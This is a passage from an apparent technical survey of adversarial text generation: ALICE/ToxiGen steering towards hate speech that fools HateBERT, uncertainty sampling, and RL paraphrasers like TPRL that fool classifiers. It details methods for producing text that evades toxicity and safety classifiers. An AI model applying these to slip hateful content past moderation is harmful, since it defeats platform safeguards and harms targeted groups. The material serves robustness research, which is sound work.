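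ALICE's texts were harder to classify than the sampled texts, but mainly for HateBERT. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured difficulty by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and AUC does not depend on the classification threshold. HateBERT's AUC fell from 0.72 on the sampled texts to 0.44 on ALICE's, which is worse than guessing. The AUC of a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell only from 0.65 to 0.59.

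They also fine-tuned both classifiers on ToxiGen, which means that they continued the training on the new texts. The results for HateBERT, as AUC, were:

| Test texts | Before | After ALICE texts | After sampled texts | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (SocialBiasFrames) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Tweets (ImplicitHateCorpus) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Texts people wrote to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
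| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning on both kinds of text raised HateBERT's scores on all three human-written test sets by 0.07 to 0.19, and RoBERTa's by 0.05 to 0.09. HateBERT improved far more on ToxiGen's own test set, so part of what it learned was probably specific to GPT-3's way of writing.

The table gives little evidence that steered texts make better training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues used equal numbers of ALICE and sampled texts, and on human-written tests HateBERT did about as well or better when trained on the sampled ones. RoBERTa did slightly better with ALICE's texts, by 0.01 to 0.03. Training on both kinds together beat training on either alone in most tests, but the combined set was also twice as large.

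### How far to trust ToxiGen's labels

A ToxiGen statement takes its label from its prompt. In the larger human evaluation, annotators judged 58% of the sampled texts from toxic prompts to be toxic and 90% of those from benign prompts to be benign. Since sampled texts make up 95% of the dataset and the two kinds of prompt are about equally common, roughly a quarter of all labels would conflict with the annotators' view. Annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech, according to the paper's abstract, but that percentage covers only texts they had already judged toxic.

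Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, call the labels "particularly noisy" for this reason. They had students relabel a sample of ToxiGen along with posts from four other datasets. On the resulting test set, 40% of which came from ToxiGen, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier reached 79% accuracy, GPT-4o 75%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77% and o4-mini 78%. With the corrected labels, accuracy was 20% higher on ToxiGen's texts, which Hartvigsen and colleagues designed to be challenging, than on the human-written ones.

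Another way to deal with the noise is filtering. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming platform Twitch, used statements from toxic prompts only if a RoBERTa classifier released with ToxiGen scored them between 0.8 and 1, and statements from benign prompts only if it scored them between 0 and 0.2. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes every text on which that classifier was undecided or confidently wrong, and those are the most useful texts for testing robustness.

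Human labels have limits too. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, annotators rated a friendly thank-you note to an online movement as non-toxic, probably because they didn't recognise the movement as misogynistic.

### How recent classifiers score on it

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest figures, from tests of five commercial moderation services in 2024. Its ToxiGen sample contained 7,800 human-labelled texts on which all annotators agreed, half of them hateful.

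| Service | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.87 | 70.3% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.83 | 61.6% |
| Amazon | 0.79 | 70.4% |
| Microsoft | 0.67 | 59.8% |
| Google Cloud | 0.65 | 62.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet its AUC shows that it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that the thresholds caused some of the errors. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), which also tests on ToxiGen, notes that moderation systems often avoid false alarms but miss hate speech as a result.

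Classifiers built on newer language models don't do much better on ToxiGen when they are trained on other data. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports results for three such classifiers trained on another collection of implicit hate speech. Their accuracy was about 80% to 82% on that collection but only 64% (Llama-3-8B), 65% (Gemma-7B) and 72% (Qwen3-8B) on ToxiGen.

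ToxiGen is still used. It supplies one of the four safety tasks on which Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) test their models in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*. Larger models may have changed the balance between missed hate and false alarms. On Persian posts, *ParsHate* (2026) found that a fine-tuned Llama-3 mostly missed implicit hate, while GPT-5 caught more of it but raised more false alarms.

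### Steering towards implicit hate

Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata (2023), in *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully*, extended ALICE to produce implicit hate speech in particular. Their target was a version of HateBERT that sorts messages into three classes: not hateful, explicitly hateful and implicitly hateful. The score of a candidate word has four terms, all with the same weight:

score(w) = λ₁ log p_LM(w) + λ₂ log(1 − p_imp) + λ₃ log F(w) + λ₄ log sim

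The language model supplies the first term, as in ALICE. The second term rises as p_imp, the classifier's probability of "implicitly hateful", falls. F(w) is a weight from a word list, and is higher for words that are more typical of implicit than of explicit hate. The last term measures how similar the text is to the examples in the prompt. This counters the tendency of steered texts to become harmless.

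Ocampo and colleagues added the terms one at a time, and human annotators checked which messages were implicitly hateful. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Terms in the score | Implicitly hateful | Misclassified, out of those | Both, out of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 72.7% | 80.2% | 58% |
| + classifier | 53.2% | 98.6% | 52% |
| + word list | 62.4% | 97.7% | 61% |
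| + similarity | 70.3% | 90.7% | 64% |

With the classifier term, almost every implicitly hateful message fooled HateBERT, but so many messages lost their intended meaning that the share of texts that were real errors fell. Adding the other two terms restored that share. Each row covers at most about 140 texts, so the differences in the last column are small. Plain GPT-3 produced a real error in more than half of its texts because HateBERT was already weak on implicit hate.

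The success rates are also somewhat generous because, unlike ToxicTrap's, they include messages that the classifier still labelled as hateful, only explicitly so.

Ocampo and colleagues split the range of 1 − p_imp into three equal parts to sort the messages by difficulty. A message is "hard" if the classifier gives "implicitly hateful" a probability below a third. Another class must then have a higher probability, so every hard message is also an error. A message that is hard for the classifier may still be obvious to a person. When the search used all four terms, 89.7% of the implicitly hateful messages were hard, 8.3% were easy and 2.1% were medium, compared with 18.7% medium for the language model alone. The search therefore tends to skip texts on which the classifier is undecided.

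They then retrained HateBERT in three rounds, each with 870 new hard messages that annotators had checked, plus existing messages of the other two classes. Recall, the share of implicit hate that the classifier found in an ordinary test set, rose from 56% to 82% in the first round and stayed there. Precision, the share of its "implicitly hateful" labels that were right, was 50% before retraining and 43%, 45% and 36% after the three rounds. F1 rose from 0.53 to a peak of 0.58 after the second round, then fell to 0.50 after the third. For example, the classifier wrongly flagged a neutral remark about the fastest land animal on the continent, apparently because people also use "animal" as an insult.

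### Influential words instead of scores

NaturalAdversaries, by Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), uses the classifier only before the writing starts. The program first finds the words in a text that most influence the classifier's decision, using either gradients or LIME, which needs only the classifier's predictions on sampled inputs. A small language model, GPT-2, learns to write a text from a list of such words and a label. To attack, the program gives GPT-2 the words with the opposite label. For the earlier soup review, GPT-2 might receive "bland" and "slow" with the label "positive", and write that a bland week ended with a wonderful slow lunch. The training teaches GPT-2 to fit texts to words and labels but does not reward it for fooling the classifier.

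For hate speech, annotators judged 73% of the gradient version's texts and 67% of the LIME version's to be natural, compared with 53% of TextFooler's. But the two versions fooled the target classifier only 21% and 30% of the time, respectively, compared with 69% for TextFooler. They did better against a classifier they had not analysed, fooling it 36% and 55% of the time. That classifier was probably just weaker on these texts, so the results are not good evidence that the influential words revealed a weakness the two classifiers share.

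The natural texts worked slightly better as training data. Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned the target classifier on 150 examples from each method and tested it on HateCheck, a set of short cases that cover common failures of hate-speech classifiers. F1 (out of 100) rose from 55.0 to 56.7 with the gradient version's texts and to 55.6 with TextFooler's. With so few training examples, a gap of about one point could easily be due to chance.

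## Writing texts on which the classifier is undecided

ALICE steers a language model towards the wrong label. A generator can also aim for texts on which the classifier is undecided, which means a score near 0.5 when there are two classes. Whether such a text makes the classifier err depends on the threshold. Suppose a toxic post scores 0.5. A platform with a threshold of 0.8 mistakenly leaves the post up, while a platform with a threshold of 0.4 correctly removes it. If the post were harmless, leaving it up would be correct and removing it would be the mistake.

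| Score of a toxic post | Entropy (bits) | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | missed | missed |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | missed | missed |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | caught | missed |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | caught | missed |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | caught | caught |

The worst error in the table is the post that scores 0.05. It also has the lowest entropy, so a generator that maximises entropy would avoid it.

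Platforms have good reasons to use thresholds other than 0.5. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, give a rule from decision theory that derives the threshold from the cost of each kind of error. If p is the probability that a post is toxic, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Removal is cheaper when

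p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A platform that considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss should use a threshold of 4/5, or 0.8. If a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/2.5, or 0.4. This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated.

The methods for writing texts on which a classifier is undecided come from research on training classifiers, but an attacker might use such texts to flood a platform's human reviewers.

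### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted to train text classifiers without paying people to label huge numbers of texts. Labelling a random sample is wasteful when a class is rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. In their method, uncertainty sampling, a rough first classifier scores every unlabelled text, and a person labels the few texts with scores closest to 0.5. The program then retrains the classifier on all the labelled texts and repeats the process. Uncertainty sampling is a form of active learning, in which the current classifier determines which examples people label next.

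Lewis and Gale compare this with an older strategy of training a classifier on the examples it gets wrong. Without labels, the program has to use the classifier's scores to guess which texts those are. If a calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives a text a score of p, the chance that it labels the text wrongly is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 0.5. An undecided text is therefore the best guess at an error when the true label is unknown. An attacker who sets out to write an insult already knows the true label and can look for errors directly.

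The test used Associated Press headlines and ten topics, each covering less than 0.5% of the headlines. For each topic, the program started with three headlines on that topic and selected four more at a time, two with scores just above 0.5 and two just below, until it had 999. For headlines about the box office, the resulting classifier had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.48 from selecting the headlines most likely to be on the topic and 0.65 from training on all 319,463 headlines. In some cases, random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do as well. Training on the 999 headlines gave better results than training on the full set for six of the ten topics, but Lewis and Gale suspect this was partly because their classifier kept too many features when the training set was large.

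Uncertainty sampling is still the most common way to select texts for labelling, according to *LLM on a Budget* (2025). A known weakness is that the most uncertain texts often resemble each other, so a batch of them can be redundant. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) therefore adds each text's entropy to a diversity score based on the distances between the candidates' vectors.

### Generating the examples to label

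An algorithm could also create examples that the classifier is uncertain about instead of searching for them. Lewis and Gale considered this for text and rejected it, because a person would probably not understand what the algorithm wrote.

Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, tried it with images. They first trained a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which computes w·φ(x) + b for an image x with the vector φ(x) and chooses the class by the sign of the result. The result is 0 on the decision boundary, so the program looks for the z that minimises

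|w·φ(G(z)) + b|

It does this by following the gradient with respect to z. People label the generated images, and the program retrains the classifier and starts again with the new boundary.

Zhu and Bento began with 50 real images of the digits 5 and 7 and added generated ones. With 250 labelled images in total, the classifier reached 76.4% accuracy on digits from a different collection, compared with 67.9% when trained on 250 real images and 70.4% when trained on all 11,000. The method did worse on digits from the same collection as the training images, where accuracy began to fall after about 100 images. Zhu and Bento suspect that the generator kept producing near copies. A generator can keep making images near the boundary, while a program that searches a finite collection eventually runs out of them. Adding one round of random selection after every five rounds of generation improved the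 results on the different collection. *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning* (2018) reports that the method did worse than random selection on both of the image collections used for training.

Labelling was also a problem, because the people who labelled the images couldn't confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs. Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses. Poor image quality was one cause, but an image halfway between a cat and a dog may have no correct label. A generated example is most useful when the classifier is undecided but a person can label it confidently. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) gets around the difficulty by generating a row of images that gradually changes from one class to the other and having a person mark where the change happens.

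### Searching for high-entropy sentences

The gradient method doesn't carry over directly to text. Quteineh, Samothrakis and Sutcliffe (2020), in *Textual Data Augmentation for Efficient Active Learning on Tiny Datasets*, used a search instead. Their method is meant for someone who has a few labelled texts and no collection of unlabelled ones. In one task, the classifier sorted questions into six types, such as questions about people or places (the TREC-6 dataset), starting with 30 questions. In the other, it sorted film reviews into positive and negative (SST-2), starting with 20.

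The smallest version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on these few texts, proposes the words. The possible sentences form a tree whose root is the start of a sentence. Each branch adds one of the K tokens to which GPT-2 gives the highest probability, with K set to 6 for questions and 15 for reviews. Even with six options per step, there are about 60 million sequences of ten tokens, so the program can't score them all. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games, to spend most of its time on promising branches. Each round of the search has four steps:

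1. **Selection.** The program moves down the tree from the root, choosing the branch with the highest priority at each step, until it reaches a point that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the K most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. **Simulation.** It completes the sentence by drawing tokens at random, weighted by GPT-2's probabilities, from the 20 or 30 most likely at each step.
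4. **Backpropagation.** It computes a reward from the classifier's probabilities for the finished sentence and records the reward and the visit at every point along the path.

The priority of a branch i is

max reward found through i + C · √(2 ln S_parent / S_i)

where S counts visits and C, set to 2, controls how much the program explores. Suppose the search has passed through "The film is" 20 times. It continued with "fun" 12 times, with a best reward of 0.90, and with "long" 3 times, with a best reward of 0.40. The priorities are 0.90 + 1.41 = 2.31 for "fun" and 0.40 + 2.83 = 3.23 for "long", so the program tries "long" next because it has explored that branch so little. If each word had received 500 out of 1,000 visits, the second term would be 0.33 for both, and "fun" would win on its reward. Game-playing programs normally use a branch's average result here. Quteineh and colleagues used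 the best one, which suits a search that needs only some good sentences from each branch.

The reward is the entropy divided by its maximum, so that it lies between 0 and 1 for any number of classes n:

H_n = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c) / log n

However, the reward is 0 if H_n is 0.95 or more, because Quteineh and colleagues expected the texts with the highest entropy to be meaningless. With two classes, an H_n of 0.95 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37. The search therefore gives no reward to reviews that score between 0.37 and 0.63, which are the closest to the decision boundary, and gives the highest rewards to reviews just outside that range.

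With six classes, the reward favours questions that fit no type well over questions that fit two types equally. A question with probabilities of 0.5 for two types and 0 for the rest lies exactly on the boundary between two labels, but its H_n is only 0.39. A question with 0.35 for one type and 0.13 for each of the other five has an H_n of 0.945, although one type is clearly ahead.

In a second version of the search, the reward is also 0 for any text too similar to the training data or to a text the program has already accepted (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In each of eight cycles, the program ran 3,000 simulations, a person labelled the 50 texts with the highest rewards, and the program retrained the classifier.

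In the comparison method, GPT-2 wrote without guidance. The program then computed the entropy of the finished texts, discarded those at or above the cut-off and sent the 50 most uncertain to be labelled. Both methods select texts by entropy, so the experiment tests whether also using it during writing helps. The table gives accuracy after eight cycles, with the total number of training texts in brackets.

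| Task | Before | Entropy and diversity | Entropy only | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 50 texts per cycle | 65% (30) | 91% (98) | 90% (94) | 88% (126) |
| Reviews, 50 texts per cycle | 73% (20) | 83% (95) | 79% (69) | 78% (124) |
| Reviews, 20 texts per cycle | 73% (20) | 81% (57) | 78% (45) | 80% (77) |

The gains of 26% and 10% reported in the paper's abstract are percentage points over the classifier trained on only the starting texts. Most of the improvement comes from having more labelled texts of any kind. The search gained 3 points over unguided generation on questions and 5 on reviews. With 20 texts per cycle, the gain on reviews was 1 point, and searching for entropy alone did 2 points worse than unguided generation.

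Gaps of this size are hard to interpret because the question test set has 500 items, so 3 points is about 15 questions, and the unguided method's accuracy rose from 84% to 88% between the seventh and eighth cycles. The search's need for fewer training texts is better evidence for it. With 73 training texts, the version with diversity reached 92% accuracy on questions, while the unguided method never exceeded 88%.

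The search added fewer training texts partly because people couldn't label some of its output and partly because new texts were capped at ten per label. Despite the cut-off, it produced "What kind!!??" and "What does IQ be?", and it treated "good movie" and "good movie!" as different texts. It also produced sensible questions on new subjects, such as "Where can an electrician find work?", when the only "where" question in the training set was about hyenas. The starting set had no questions beginning with "when". The search generated some that began "What kind, when...", and the person who labelled them corrected the wording, so some of the improvement may come from this editing.

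### Retrieving real sentences near the boundary

Ru and colleagues avoid unreadable output by using generation only to decide where to look. Their method, AUSDS (adversarial uncertainty sampling in discrete space), starts with a batch of labelled sentences and computes a vector for each. It then moves each vector towards the decision boundary. The simplest way is a single step along the gradient of the training loss L, which measures how badly the classifier predicts the known label:

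x′ = x + λ ∇L(x)

A higher loss means a lower probability for the known label, so the step leads towards another class. A slower alternative, DeepFool, repeats small steps to find the smallest change that switches the label. The program then looks up the unlabelled sentences whose vectors are closest to x′. It mixes these with some random sentences so that the search doesn't stay in one small area, and selects the most uncertain ones for labelling. *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search* also creates a point near the boundary and then requests a label for the closest real example.

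Ordinary uncertainty sampling runs the classifier on the whole collection in every round of selection. AUSDS runs it on a few sentences and searches an index of stored vectors for the rest, which made each round 10 to 52 times faster across five datasets. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, changed much less. The table shows the DeepFool version with 2% and 10% of each dataset labelled.

| Task | Random selection | Uncertainty sampling | AUSDS |
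|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 87.8 → 90.3 | 87.7 → 91.3 | 88.7 → 91.6 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 49.5 → 51.4 | 49.1 → 51.4 | 50.2 → 51.2 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 67.3 → 71.2 | 62.1 → 71.5 | 67.9 → 71.6 |
| News topics | 89.9 → 92.2 | 90.3 → 93.0 | 90.7 → 93.1 |

With 10% of the data labelled, AUSDS and uncertainty sampling score within about 0.3 points of each other on every task. AUSDS leads more clearly when labels are scarce, although the 62.1% for uncertainty sampling is unreliable because the five runs differed widely.

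Uncertainty sampling sometimes did worse than picking texts at random. When Ru and colleagues replaced BERT with an older language model, ELMo, random selection reached 81.6% accuracy on two-class film reviews with 2% of the texts labelled, and uncertainty sampling reached 78.2%. With 10% labelled, they reached 84.4% and 82.2%. Yet in a separate check on the five-class reviews, uncertainty sampling's full search found the texts with the smallest margins of any method. Ru and colleagues explain that the boundary of a classifier trained on very few examples moves quickly, so texts close to it now may be far from it after the next update. AUSDS is fast enough to select new texts after every batch.

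People wrote all the texts that AUSDS selects, so the person labelling them can usually understand them. But the closest real sentence may be some distance from the boundary, and the texts AUSDS selected had larger margins than those from the full search. Retrieval also can't show how a classifier would handle an insult that nobody in the collection has used. A generator might write such an insult, and someone testing robustness may care most about texts like these.

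### Ambiguous, unfamiliar or meaningless

Besides ambiguous texts and unfamiliar ones, a generator can produce texts that make no sense, such as "Walnut the of absolute", which have no correct label at all. Texts of all three kinds can score 0.5, so entropy doesn't distinguish them, but other measures can help:

| Kind of text | Predictions of several models | Perplexity | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
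| Ambiguous | each model tends to be undecided | usually ordinary | understand it but may disagree on the label |
| Unfamiliar | models often contradict each other | often high | agree if they know the expression |
| Meaningless | either pattern can occur | usually high | cannot label it |

Mutual information can separate many ambiguous texts from unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't reliably detect nonsense, because the models may agree or disagree on it. Perplexity can detect nonsense, but filtering out texts with high perplexity would also remove new slang. The cut-off in the tree search is cruder still, because it discards a clear sentence with an entropy of 0.96 and keeps a garbled one with an entropy of 0.94.

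Quteineh, Samothrakis and Sutcliffe (2022), in *Enhancing Task-Specific Distillation in Small Data Regimes through Language Generation*, replaced the cut-off with a second classifier. The target classifier, or student, is small, and the second one, the teacher, is a larger model trained on the same few examples. The search rewards the difference in their entropies:

reward = H(student) − H(teacher)

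An ambiguous text might have an entropy of 1.00 for the student and 0.95 for the teacher, and the reward is the difference, 0.05. If the student is at 0.95 and the teacher at 0.10, the reward is 0.85, and the student probably has yet to learn the text. If a text makes no sense, the teacher should be uncertain too. The teacher labels the generated texts, so nobody has to read them.

With 60 film reviews as a starting point, this method raised the accuracy of the smallest student from 68.2% to 82.3%. Replacing random words in the starting reviews, an older way to make more training data, gave 75.5%. The tree search contributed little. When GPT-2 wrote without guidance and the program kept only texts with a positive difference, accuracy reached 80.7%. With four times as many generated texts and results averaged over ten training runs, the search improved on this filtered, unguided writing by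 1.7 points for the smallest student and made no difference for a larger one.

The method fails when the teacher is confidently wrong. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the student was already more accurate than its teacher (85.2% versus 82.6%), and training on the teacher's labels lowered the student's accuracy to 80.7%. Low teacher entropy shows only that the teacher is confident, so the reward can be just as high for nonsense that the teacher labels confidently.

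Another approach measures how easily a classifier's prediction changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the small change r to a sentence's vector h that alters the predicted probabilities most:

maximise KL( p(y | h) ‖ p(y | h + r) ), with the length of r at most ε

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program groups sentences by their r and selects one from the centre of each group for labelling. This method matched or beat four others on four datasets. Selecting by entropy did poorly on news topics, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to badly calibrated scores. But their method also spreads its choices across groups, so part of its advantage may come from diversity. When they tested a related measure without grouping, it generally did worse than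 one with grouping.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that it is still unclear how perplexity relates to a text's difficulty for the classifier. A rival method that selects texts by how badly a masked language model predicts their words was second best on film reviews but did poorly on medical abstracts.

### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Recent generators that aim for uncertainty mostly work on tasks other than text classification. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning questions that are hard for three versions of a solver. Each version answers a question ten times. If p̂ is the share of the most common answer among all 30, the reward is

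r = min(p̂, 1 − p̂) + 0.5 · D − repetition penalty

where D is the entropy of the three versions' most common answers, divided by its maximum. D is 0 if the three agree and 1 if all of them differ.

Suppose all three versions favour the same answer to a question, but each gives it only half the time. Without the penalty, the reward is 0.5 + 0 = 0.50. If, on a second question, two versions always give one answer and the third always gives another, p̂ is 0.67 and D is 0.58, so the reward is 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62. The second question gets a higher reward because the versions disagree with each other, even though the pooled answers are less evenly split. The same approach could steer a text generator towards unfamiliar texts rather than ambiguous ones, but a meaningless question can also produce three different answers.

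*Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026), a system that trains itself on images and text, uses the highest entropy among the first five tokens of an answer as a sign of uncertainty. For image generation, it multiplies the reward by a quality score for the written instructions, so poor instructions can't get a high reward. A similar score could replace the entropy cut-off in text generation, since it would penalise nonsense directly without rejecting clear texts on which the classifier is undecided.

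More uncertainty doesn't always make better training data. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on detecting camouflaged objects in photographs. The program grouped unlabelled photographs, found the groups on which the detector was least certain and generated more images like them, but the paper reports that this didn't help. Its title suggests the explanation is that the images were concentrated on a few groups, not that the detector was uncertain about them. That would fit the earlier experiments, in which Zhu and Bento's near copies lowered accuracy and a diversity rule improved the tree search.

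*BARRED* (2026) and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generate texts near the limits of a written policy to train guard models. These texts do not necessarily score near 0.5.

*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains a language model to keep its answers away from a safety classifier's decision boundary. Near the boundary, the classifier is more likely to block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through, so the two models work better together if the language model avoids borderline answers. In the paper's experiments, this made the combined system safer and more useful. But according to the paper, the method can backfire if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, because the language model may then produce more of it.

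## Rewarding a generator for confusing the classifier

TextFooler and ALICE start from scratch with each text. If replacing "bland" fools the classifier in one review, TextFooler still has to test that word in the next. Training a generator on the classifier's score instead lets it learn which kinds of rewriting work. Training takes many queries, but each attack afterwards needs only a few. However, ordinary backpropagation can't carry the training signal from the score to the generator's weights.

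### Why gradients stop at a sampled word

Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient, which only works if a small change in the weights causes a small change in the result. An image generator meets this condition because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and the classifier's score changes with them. But a language model computes a probability for every token and then draws one. If a small weight change raises the probability of "bland" from 0.30 to 0.31, a sentence that already contained "bland" will usually stay the same, and so will its score. The gradient of the score is then zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weights, even if the attacker has the classifier's files.

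Policy-gradient learning gets around this by working with the average reward over all the sentences the generator might write. If the generator rewrites a text x as x′ with probability π(x′ | x), and the rewrite earns a reward r(x′), the average is

J = Σ_x′ π(x′ | x) · r(x′)

This average does change smoothly with the weights, because the probabilities do. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so

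∇J = Σ_x′ π(x′ | x) · r(x′) · ∇log π(x′ | x)

This is again an average over the generator's sentences, and a program can estimate it by sampling a few of them. It never needs the gradient of the reward, so a classifier that returns only a score is enough. The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each sampled sentence, it changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ + η · (r(x′) − b) · ∇log π(x′ | x)

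where η is the learning rate and b is a baseline, such as the average of earlier rewards.

Suppose a generator knows only two ways to rewrite "The soup was bland" and gives each a probability of 0.5. The reward is 1 minus the classifier's score for "negative", the baseline is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. The program samples each sentence once:

| Sampled sentence | Score for "negative" | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Change to its own logit | Change to the other logit |
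|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup lacked flavour | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| The soup was delicate | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

At equal probabilities, the gradient of a sentence's log-probability is 0.5 for its own logit and −0.5 for the other. Multiplying these gradients by ±0.30 and averaging over the two samples raises the logit of "delicate" by 0.15 and lowers the other by the same amount. The probability of "delicate" rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and the average reward from 0.50 to 0.54.

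The baseline matters when the sample is lopsided. If the program had drawn only "lacked flavour", an update without a baseline would have made that sentence more likely, since its reward is positive, while an update with the baseline would have made it less likely. REINFORCE finds the right direction on average even without a baseline, but it needs more samples.

A real generator builds a sentence from many tokens, and the update applies the same factor to all of them, including those that didn't help fool the classifier. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) also describes how a generator that starts from random weights writes mostly gibberish that earns no reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually start with a model that can already write.

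Fooling the classifier can't be the only goal, however, because "delicate", like "unhurried" in the earlier soup review, may be a compliment.

### TPRL

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, start with FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, and first train it to paraphrase. They collected about 560,000 pairs of sentences with similar meanings and kept the 96,073 in which the wording and word order differed enough. They then trained the paraphraser further with a reward for a rewrite x̂ of a text x with the true label y:

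r = 0.5 · (1 − p(y | x̂)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x̂)

Kassem and Saad call the first term confusion. The second, mutual implication, is the average of the probability that x implies x̂ and the probability that x̂ implies x, as estimated by another model. They preferred this to comparing sentence vectors, which can rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar.

TPRL (Targeted Paraphrasing via Reinforcement Learning) rewards confident errors more than undecided scores, so "confusion" here does not mean uncertainty. If the classifier gives the true label a probability p of 0.5, the first term contributes 0.25 to the reward, and if p is 0.02, the term contributes 0.49. Favoring undecided scores would require a term that peaks at p = 0.5, such as the smaller of p and 1 − p.

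TPRL trains the generator with a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which follows the same principle as REINFORCE but limits how much one update can change the probabilities. It also subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence when the generator's word probabilities move away from those of the original paraphraser. Without this penalty, the generator could start producing incoherent text.

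Kassem and Saad tested the method against five classifiers from the BERT family, using film reviews with two and with five classes, news topics, offensive tweets and sentences from a white supremacist forum. The generator never learned to fool the BERT-base hate-speech classifier.

In the human evaluation, three annotators judged each of 100 rewritten film reviews, 36 of them from TPRL. By majority vote, 72% of TPRL's rewrites were valid, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two older methods that rewrite whole sentences. With only 36 texts, the 72% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about what the annotators judged. The main text refers to matching sentiment, but the annotators' printed instructions were about whether two sentences have fully or partially the same meaning. The human evaluation did not cover hate speech or offensive tweets.

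The method that rewrites texts in styles such as poetry or Shakespeare had the lowest validity and fooled the classifiers most often. The classifiers correctly labelled 28% to 37% of its texts, compared with 35% to 42% of TPRL's and 63% to 90% of those from TPRL's paraphraser without the reward. The reward made the paraphraser's output harder to classify, but some of that difficulty comes from changed meanings.

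Kassem and Saad then added TPRL's texts to the training data, leaving out any with a mutual implication below 0.5, and trained new classifiers. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent:

| Classifier | Forum sentences (hate speech) | Offensive tweets | TPRL's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 84.8 → 85.1 | 34.8 → 42.3 |
| BERT-large | – | 85.1 → 85.6 | 41.5 → 44.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.9 → 92.5 | 84.0 → 85.0 | 37.3 → 43.4 |
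| RoBERTa-large | 92.5 → 92.1 | 85.9 → 84.5 | 40.3 → 49.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 89.5 → 92.3 | 84.7 → 85.9 | 34.7 → 47.8 |

Accuracy on ordinary texts rose in 19 of 23 cases across the five datasets, with an average gain of about half a point over all 23. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so many of these differences could be chance. Accuracy on TPRL's own texts rose more, by 3 to 13 points, but every retrained classifier still got more than half of those texts wrong. If only 72% of the texts kept their original label, a perfect classifier would score about 72% on this test, so the retrained classifiers are closer to the best possible score than their accuracy suggests.

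Training on texts made to fool one classifier often helped another. DeBERTa reached 93.8% on the forum sentences when trained on texts aimed at RoBERTa-base, compared with 92.3% when trained on texts aimed at DeBERTa itself. But RoBERTa-large fell from 85.9% to 72.1% on offensive tweets after training on texts aimed at BERT-base. Several other failed runs on the tweets also ended at exactly 72.1%, which suggests that these classifiers were giving every tweet the same label.

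### A reward with conditions

A weighted sum lets a generator make up for a loss of meaning by fooling the classifier more. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, wanted to rule this out. Their reward is

r = max(0, min(α, k · δ · V))

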